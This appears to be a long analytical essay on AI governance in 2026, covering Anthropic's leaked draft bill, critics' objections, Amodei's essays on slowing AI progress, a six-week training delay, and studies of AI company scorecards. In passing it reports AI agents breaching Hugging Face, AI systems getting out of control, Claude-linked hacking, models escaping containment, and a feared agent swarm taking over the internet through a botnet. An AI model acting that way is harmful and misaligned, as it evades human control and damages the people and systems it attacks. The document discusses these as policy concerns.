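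In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July with bipartisan support. Both bills called for outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves and accept payment from the companies they examined, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

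The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft had made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. Listing only harms that count against blocking could decide a close case, though a judge would hardly ignore the harm from not blocking the model, since that would be the whole subject of the government's petition.

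The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, which is called preemption. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a new Illinois law would have lost much of their force, though laws on child safety and civil rights would have remained in effect. The FRONTIER Act had a similar provision. Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model.

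Under the draft, the Commerce Department would never have had the power to set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim thought this was indefensible for a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year. But he thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

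### Anthropic's reply to the critics

Within three days, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied on X. He said that members of Congress had asked what the company's framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He answered the main complaints one by one, and by early December Amodei had gone further on some of them.

| Complaint | Cimino's reply in October | Amodei's position by 7 December |
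|---|---|---|
| The draft overrides too many state laws | The wording was "not precise enough", and Anthropic would revise it | Federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed |
| A dangerous model is too hard to block | Courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government never uses the power | Government should be able to block training runs as well as releases, through a defined process |
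| The harm thresholds are too high | They came from California law, but it was probably time to reconsider them | An agency should block models that reach set capabilities without matching safeguards |

Cimino gave the most detail about state laws. He said the new wording would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He was conceding a specific point that critics had raised, days after a spokesperson had defended the original wording, so criticism is by far the most likely cause of the change.

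His answer about the thresholds was weaker. California uses 50 deaths or injuries to define the catastrophes that companies must plan for. Anthropic's draft used the same figure to set when the government could step in, and also required the danger to be imminent. A figure that is reasonable for planning can be much too high for intervention, because a company can plan years ahead, while a court that has to wait until 50 deaths are imminent may have only days to act.

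Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that Cimino had addressed particular concerns "on the margin". But he thought Cimino had missed, or would not acknowledge, what was wrong with the bill as a whole and with the decision to circulate it. When a company gives Congress a draft, legislators treat it as the company's request, and later compromises start from there. Anthropic had offered this draft as late as September, after a summer of incidents in which AI systems got out of control. Mowshowitz inferred that the company would tolerate a law he considered unacceptable. In his view, Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about the government being unable to enforce them against everyone.

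If Mowshowitz was right, better wording on state laws would not have solved the problem, because the fault lay in Anthropic's priorities. His main example was the power to block a model, which Cimino had compared to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that officials can weigh harms against benefits for those ordinary dangers, but that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the company. For AI, he wanted the government to stop the model first and argue about it in court immediately afterward.

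Anthropic had some reason to fear the government. The administration had already used informal pressure to block one of the company's models, Fable 5, and Mowshowitz himself called its handling of the matter terrible. But that experience is an argument for a clear procedure with quick court review, which he also wanted, rather than for making the government prove its case before it can act at all.

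### What Anthropic revised

Later in October, Calvin listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic, including the draft bill, and Amodei replied at length. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the bill better and took responsibility, but said that Anthropic had made many sacrifices for safety that outweighed Calvin's list.

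On 30 November, Amodei published his principles for AI legislation, which differed from the draft on exactly the points that had drawn criticism. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter summary of the essay, notes that under the principles a government agency could stop a company from training a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent risk. Agencies would test models themselves or license others to do so, which would address Bullock's worry about self-certified auditors. States could go further than federal law in most areas.

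By 7 December, Anthropic had changed its stated position but had not produced the revised bill that Cimino had promised. In a statement that day, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published in Chinese translation, Amodei said he was not sure the company would draft new legislative language at all, and that an informal set of ideas for different legislators to borrow from might work better.

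In the same statement, Amodei admitted that Anthropic was wrong to package the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and that the text preempted too much state law. He also disclosed that he had not read it. He said that in a serious attempt to pass a law, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, and that he had done something similar for SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He said the draft was not even meant as the starting point of a negotiation.

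This answers Mowshowitz's main charge, though mostly by denying it. I find it believable that the draft was careless and did not reflect a secret strategy. But Anthropic's spokesperson had told the press that Congress should act on these policies, and the offices that received the draft could not have known that the chief executive had not read it. A legislator in a hurry might have introduced it largely unchanged.

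Amodei also defended court review with an argument his critics had not considered. In his experience, agencies that can block a product at will often become lax because nobody makes them justify what they approve, while those that must explain themselves to a court tend to be more rigorous. He may be right about some agencies, but courts can review an emergency order after it is issued as well as before, so his argument does not count against Mowshowitz's proposal.

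Criticism was probably the main reason for Cimino's promise. Its influence on the November principles is less clear. Amodei had been writing about slowing AI development since September, and his policy staff were already working on those ideas when the draft leaked. In early November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, which made a stronger law more realistic. A public statement against Anthropic that month also cited the company's lobbying. The change on state laws most closely matches what critics had demanded in October.

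Anthropic could only propose legislation. Members of Congress had the power to pass it, and the advocates' influence depended on that power. If Encode and others who had campaigned for AI safety laws told legislators that Anthropic's bill was worse than nothing, the legislators most interested in the subject would have little reason to sponsor it. Anthropic's influence with those legislators came mainly from its reputation as the company that wanted regulation, and the draft was weakening that reputation.

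Changing course also required little of Anthropic, which did not have to delay a model, spend money or give up anything it already had. A promise to support stricter rules has little effect on a company until a legislature is about to pass them. Amodei said that Anthropic would support or seek to amend state and federal bills depending on how well they matched his principles. The next Congress will give him the chance to do so, and a vote on a bill that lets an agency halt one of Anthropic's own training runs would be a much better test than the revision of a draft.

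## The statement against Anthropic and the delay of its next model, autumn 2026

On 18 November 2026, a group of scientists, writers and campaigners said in a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". Twelve days later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company did not present the delay as a response to the statement, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling for slower AI development since the summer.

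### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay

In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists Amodei among the signers and reports the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* was much more enthusiastic and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

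Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic around 9 September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the initial stage of training a model. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing toward AI that could improve itself. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several current employees publicly supported him. One was Evan Hubinger, a safety lead, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

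*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which Amodei said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

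Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believed current models showed many of the relevant faults, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. He wanted leading AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

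Anthropic committed only to bringing in the evaluators. They would have access much like an employee's, and would report incidents, help assess how the company trained its models, and check whether it followed its own safety practices. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Nolan reported that the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

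Coxon's resignation probably did not prompt this plan, since Anthropic would have had only a few days to design it and Amodei had already signed the July letter. The resignation may have affected when Amodei published the essay or how far he went in it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were making AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares, and he did not want to give Amodei, its chief executive, so much power. Amodei was not proposing pure self-regulation, since he had asked governments to require other companies to accept evaluators too, but Anthropic would choose its own evaluators until governments acted.

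Anthropic kept its promise fairly quickly. In October, it reached an agreement with METR and let the group's researchers study internal data and interview staff. METR used this access to document the trend that worried Anthropic's critics. In November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

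### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

The October dispute grew out of Anthropic's leaked draft bill. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, and Amodei replied two days later, as Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported. Mowshowitz reproduced the nine things Calvin held against Anthropic and summarized Amodei's answers:

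| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips; deals for $500 billion in computing power; Claude "leading" 26 percent of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before his call to slow down |
| The rewritten safety policy, without its pause commitment; a separate, weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on models used inside the company | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
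| A letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration; the remark "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he took responsibility |

Amodei conceded only the complaints about things Anthropic had said or written, and the company had already retreated from two of those, the letter and the bill. He conceded none of the complaints about its research, spending or safety policy. Those were harder to concede because acting on them would have affected how Anthropic built its models.

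Amodei mostly asked people to judge the company's record as a whole, and listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer to Anthropic's disadvantage. For example, the company had its Mythos models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. He wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also cited Anthropic's support for SB 53 and export controls, its refusal to sell to companies controlled by China, and biological safeguards so strict that biologists joked about them.

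Mowshowitz accepted that these decisions involved sacrifices, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. Even if every sacrifice was voluntary, a good record elsewhere does not resolve a specific complaint. For example, holding back Mythos for four months did not strengthen the compliance framework.

Amodei's defense of the rewritten policy looks somewhat better because Anthropic later delayed a model even though no rule required it to. But without a rule, nobody outside the company could count on the delay beforehand or insist that it continue.

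### The statement of 18 November

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence text timed for Anthropic's share sale. The signers complained that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They said the company used its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They called on people to reject what they saw as a reckless attempt to gain power.

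In a short introduction, the organizers explained why they had singled out Anthropic when its rivals were in the same race. They argued that Anthropic alone presented itself as an AI safety company and used that reputation for commercial and political gain. Their objection was mainly one of principle, since it concerned the gap between what the company told people and what it did.

The evidence for the charges is uneven. In September, Amodei had written that self-improvement was starting to happen at Anthropic and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". "Quietly" fairly describes some changes that Anthropic left out of its summaries in 2024 and 2025, but the company openly announced the end of its pause commitment. The leaked bill gives some support to the charge about regulation, though Anthropic had also backed SB 53.

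Amodei disputed the idea of a reckless race in his second essay, published on 30 November. He wrote that by a "race to the top" he meant setting an example that would push other companies to behave better, not rushing to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI. But he admitted that the strategy worked best for the leading company and that being ahead also sped up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) bases its main objection on this admission. It argues that if even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", drawing rivals into both the race to the top and a faster race to build AI is not worth it.

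The organizers named about 90 signers when the statement appeared. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, three Fields medalists and the novelist Joanne Harris. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project and leaders of PauseAI signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of developing AI faster. In its newsletter *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

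The range of signers made it hard for Anthropic to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction. But they wanted very different things. PauseAI wants a halt, while Verdon would presumably oppose a law imposing one. They could agree that Anthropic's reputation was undeserved, and the statement contained no specific demands of the company.

Nobody on the original list gave an affiliation with METR, Redwood Research or GovAI, and Calvin was not on it either. METR had a good reason not to sign, because it was assessing Anthropic from the inside and needed to be seen as impartial. Other groups may have worried about access or money. Karnofsky had already said that Anthropic employees' friendships and likely donations were an obstacle to impartial review, and the share sale was about to make those employees richer. But people also decline to sign statements because they disagree with the wording,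 and a missing name does not show which reason applied.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters that day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and that Coxon spoke to them. The statement, unlike the protest, made no clear demand.

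### What Anthropic delayed

Some news reports on 30 November said that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model, while others said that it had paused the release of new ones. It had done both:

| Activity | What changed |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the next model | Moved from November to January, with a longer delay if Anthropic is not satisfied by then |
| Using a frontier model fully inside the company | Pushed back |
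| General release of new frontier models | Paused |
| Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A trial wait of 14 days after training |
| Staff | More than 100 people moving to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved |

The six-week delay applies only to pretraining. Nolan's headline referred to the model's release, which will presumably also come later if training starts later. Eadicicco instead reported the pause on general releases, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) lists as a separate measure. Anthropic did not stop developing AI, and Amodei still considered a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

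He said the company had decided that its security and alignment were not yet good enough for the next generation of models. It would use the time to improve the protection of the model's weights and the model's alignment. The staff who had already moved came mainly from teams that train models or run them for users, and the next group included several senior leaders. Amodei said the delay had also helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

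Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, the delay would use up about half that lead. The actual loss may be smaller, since OpenAI had also paused training and shelved a model that autumn.

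LessWrong readers argued about whether the delay was genuine. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public announcement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

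The doubt is reasonable because computers that aren't pretraining one model can be used for another. But a company would have little reason to move more than 100 people, including senior leaders, just to disguise a normal gap between training runs. METR can also find out what happened more easily than most outsiders, if its access covers the training schedule.

### How much the waiting period would slow things down

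Amodei proposed a law that would bar companies, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could then extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, which it calls an experiment and "a first small step". The Straits Times described the difference as a sign of how hard it was to balance safety against pressure from investors.

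The wait would slow a loop in which a new model speeds up research and the research produces a better model sooner. Amodei wanted to prevent "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He did not object to companies using AI to write code for filtering data and to make their chips run more efficiently, as they have for years.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimated what a 14-day delay would achieve. If Anthropic builds six more generations of models before it loses control of them, waits 14 days for each, and nothing else advances during the waits, the delays would add 6 × 14 = 84 days.

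Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which researchers carry on with the best AI model they have already deployed. Because the deployed model is only slightly behind the new one, they lose much less time than if research stopped.

| Length of each wait | Delay if research stops for six waits | Delay estimated by Gould and Bostock |
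|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 126 days |

In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Even 60-day waits would add up to slightly less than a year if research stopped completely during each one, which it would not. The estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about AI progress, but Gould and Bostock are probably right that the waiting period alone cannot provide the time Amodei wanted. The wait might still give Anthropic a chance to notice a fault in a new model before using it to build the next one.

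Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving AI capabilities. Making a model better at following instructions, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. If the company already spends about two weeks testing a new model before using it for research, a 14-day wait will change little.

Häggström wanted Anthropic to stop unconditionally. He compared its position to driving toward a precipice in thick fog, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour does not help much. A LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, had already argued against stopping alone. In the commenter's hypothetical example, things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops AI quickly and a 60 percent chance if a rival does, so Anthropic would lower the odds by stopping alone and letting the rival take over.

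That argument depends on Anthropic being so much safer and on its rivals not slowing down in response. It is also an argument against stopping, so it does not show that 14 days is the right length. Anthropic could have chosen a month and remained in the race.

### Whether the critics caused the delay

The case that criticism influenced Anthropic rests partly on timing. Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after the statement and the protest, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. The delay also addressed the critics' main complaint. In October, Amodei had dismissed Calvin's points about using Claude to speed up AI research as ordinary business, but by the end of November he had put a small limit on that use.

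But Anthropic probably decided on at least part of this before 18 November. Pretraining had been due to begin that month, and the company had been moving staff to safety work for some time. It had also fixed thousands of security problems by the time Amodei published the essay. AI tools can fix such problems quickly, so the number is not proof, but all this would have been a lot to decide and carry out in twelve days.

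In September, Amodei had also named self-improvement as his first concern, so he did not need the statement to draw his attention to it. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research. Stricter security for the next model followed naturally from that, regardless of the criticism.

Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" and that Anthropic had acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". In context, "proactively" means before any incident, so Anthropic could still have been responding to its critics. His explanation is therefore stronger evidence against a hidden incident than against the influence of critics, though he did not credit them.

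Some people suspected another motive. Nolan reported rumors from the weekend before the announcement that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), Anthropic did publish four cryptography papers on the day of the announcement, based on results from an unreleased model. Such a discovery could have made Anthropic more worried about theft of its models without contradicting Amodei, since a discovery is not an incident, but there is no direct evidence that it had this effect.

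Government pressure explains some of the measures better than others. The White House accord of 29 September encouraged companies to accept embedded evaluators, but Anthropic had offered to accept them seventeen days earlier. The accord may have influenced the movement of staff. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic and five other companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither step required Anthropic to delay training. Amodei also knew that Congress was about to change hands and that calls for restrictions were growing, so he had reason to show that his own proposals were practical.

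OpenAI's slowdown may also have mattered. RogerDearnaley noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems, and that both companies had made it harder for Chinese developers to copy their models' abilities by training on the models' output. If Anthropic was less afraid of losing its lead, it could delay a model more easily. This explanation fits Anthropic's conduct well, since Amodei had long argued against stopping while others continued.

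Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened on 30 November, as Nolan reported, and closed 15.9 percent higher, at $106.45, according to ABC News. The week before, they had fallen below their initial price of $83. Investors evidently did not see the announcement as a disaster, but the rise does not show that Amodei acted to please them, because he could not have known in advance how they would react.

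Commercial interest and criticism are also hard to separate. Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it recruit staff and win customers, and critics were attacking that reputation just as the company went public. If Anthropic delayed the model partly to protect its reputation, the critics would have succeeded by making its original plan worse for business.

The statement probably had little influence on the decision to delay training, though it may have affected how Amodei presented the decision and what he announced alongside it. Pressure from employees is a more plausible influence. Many of them had signed the July letter, and some had publicly supported Coxon before Amodei published his first essay. They could also leave, as Coxon did, and take skills that Anthropic needed to train its next model.

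## Studies of whether outside pressure changes companies

A single case, such as Anthropic's delayed training run, rarely shows whether criticism changed what the company did. Studies that score many companies, or the same companies several times, could in principle provide better evidence. So far they have shown that AI companies will publish more when a scorer asks them to, but not that a bad score ever led a company to strengthen a requirement in its safety framework.

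### Promises made to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what the models could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the sixteen companies kept these commitments.

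They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if, by the end of 2024, it had published evidence of doing what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent fits its other results.

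A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because the companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how they did so, and too much detail could help a thief. A high score can also mean little. The average for watermarking was 92 percent, partly because companies that make no images or audio passed automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

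The study also has no scores from before the commitments, so it cannot show whether they changed anything. The first seven signers averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better, so the gap may not mean that signing early led companies to do more. For example, a company that already tested its models could keep a promise to test them without changing anything. The researchers recommended that signers of any future commitments report on their actions after six months, partly to show which actions they would not have taken otherwise.

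### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies since 2024. Its president, Max Tegmark, criticized OpenAI's 2025 revision. In the first round of grades, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

For the fourth edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute's staff gathered public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weigh as they liked. The institute converted the grades to points, with 4.0 for an A, and averaged them. The scores can be set beside those in the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025):

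| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |

Of these scores, only Meta's rose. More should have risen if bad grades reliably pushed companies to improve. But small changes mean little, because the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators since the previous edition. OpenAI's overall grade, for example, fell from C+ to C on a difference of 0.03 points.

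Meta published a more detailed safety framework after receiving a D. The institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Those deadlines explain Meta's change at least as well as the grade does.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− between the two editions, even though the company had dropped its pause commitment, its best-known promise, from the framework. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged the company to reverse it. The reviewers may have valued the new Risk Reports and outside reviews more than the lost commitment. Anthropic had not restored the commitment by early December.

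The institute also told OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model inside the company before using it widely. OpenAI tightened its internal safeguards that August but attributed the change to the Hugging Face breach, which happened in the same month the institute published its advice.

The index has probably had the most effect on what companies tell the institute. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the first time. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so a company can raise its score just by replying. The replies can be useful because they cover subjects, such as whistleblower policies, that some companies have not published in full. But companies can also stop replying, as xAI did in 2026, when its grades fell most in governance and information sharing.

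A company may also promise more in its reply than it delivers. The 2025 edition reported that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had indicated it was working on a plan for existential risk. In the next edition, the reviewers again gave the company an F in that area.

Companies have some grounds for treating the institute as an opponent. It grades them partly on whether they endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. One of its reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel, Nathan Calvin, publicly criticized Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026. These facts make the grades easier for a company to dismiss, even though they don't make the grades wrong.

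### SaferAI's ratings

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading the frameworks on 21 indicators to promote "a race to the top". The nonprofit SaferAI has done something similar in more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise earns more points than a phrase such as "we may consider".

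Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 and the median company 18. Low scores are unsurprising because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company could have scored 54 percent by copying the best passage on each subject from the other frameworks, so at least some of the weak wording was a choice.

SaferAI's method is well suited to detecting a weakened framework, because it scores only the text. Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both lost points:

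- **Google DeepMind** had defined one threshold partly by an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research. It now referred only to "historical rates". It also removed the names of its oversight councils and allowed itself to consider marginal risk relative to competitors.
- **xAI** changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

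Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes and contrasted them with Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which came with a long explanation. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, almost a year after SaferAI first rated the company, so the prospect of another rating did not stop it from weakening the text.

SaferAI's ratings are harder to interpret for Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite. SaferAI had criticized the rewrite as vaguer, and Anthropic did not put the missing detail back. Anthropic's score was lower in 2025 than in SaferAI's first ratings, but SaferAI had changed its method in between. It first counted research papers and system cards as well as frameworks, and later counted only frameworks. A company that publishes a lot of research could therefore lose points without changing its policy.

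SaferAI's clearest influence on a framework came from helping to write one. It contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24 percent, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this contribution. G42's framework may well be good, but its score is weak evidence of that because SaferAI also designed the test.

The ratings also show little about whether companies keep their written commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had committed in its framework to sharing test results.

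### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to explain their reasons "through public updates" if they changed their approach, according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post that reproduces the text. The unexplained changes at Google DeepMind and xAI therefore appear to conflict with this promise, which both companies had made.

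The Midas Project (2025) tracked the sixteen companies and reported after the deadline that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. More companies had signed by then, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). When Stelling and colleagues did their study, twelve signers had published frameworks and six had not.

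Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft that same month. Companies rarely finish such documents together by chance, so the summit deadline probably had an effect. But governments had set that deadline and the companies had agreed to it. The Midas Project released its tracker only when the deadline arrived, too late to have prompted the frameworks already published.

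The tracker could still have put pressure on companies that were late or had published only drafts. When xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025, it left out the draft's specific capability thresholds, though the change would have counted as progress in a tally of finished frameworks. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its announcement of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic also claimed that its policy "did encourage" other companies to adopt similar standards, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. This is plausible, but like many of the critics' claims, it relies on timing. METR was promoting the same idea, and the White House had already begun collecting safety promises from all three companies.

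### Where scoring did change something

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the best evidence that a scorecard changed what AI companies do. It measures how open companies are about their data, computing power, models and users, so safety is only part of it. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten companies on 100 indicators using public information, and the average score was 37.

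*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked companies to write reports about themselves, and fourteen did. The average score rose to 58. On average, each company disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. The companies wrote these reports for the index, so the new disclosures are hard to explain without it. Some disclosures were easy for the companies to make, such as a statement that they had not used human labor to create training data. Others were more informative, such as how much computing power the companies had used.

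The gains did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of about 41 for thirteen companies. The researchers had revised the indicators and added some companies that scored badly, so this average is not directly comparable with the earlier one. But Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, and the new indicators may not fully explain these drops. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the energy and computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

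Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, a ranking can push low-ranked companies to catch up but will do little to make leading companies go further.

Auditors showed publicly that facial recognition products from Amazon and Microsoft identified gender less accurately for some groups of people than for others, and both companies then released updated versions. *Saving Face* (2020) compared gender identification with other tasks the same products performed. The differences between groups were smallest for gender identification, the task the auditors had publicized, and large differences remained on other tasks.

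This comparison is valuable because it covers different tasks within the same company. If Amazon had become better at building fair products in general, the other tasks should have improved too. Gender may have been easier to fix, but the pattern suggests that companies mostly corrected what the auditors had measured. Anyone with access to the product could also repeat the test, whereas outsiders cannot as easily check whether an AI company has secured its model weights.

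A scorecard may also influence companies indirectly, through campaigners who use it. Wang and colleagues describe research by Kogen (2024) on an index that rates technology and telecommunications companies on their users' rights. Kogen studied internal documents, interviewed representatives of companies and civil society groups, and found that the index had given campaigners clear, newsworthy and usable information. Its influence may therefore show up in their campaigns rather than in companies' responses to their scores.

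### Boycotts and self-regulation in other industries

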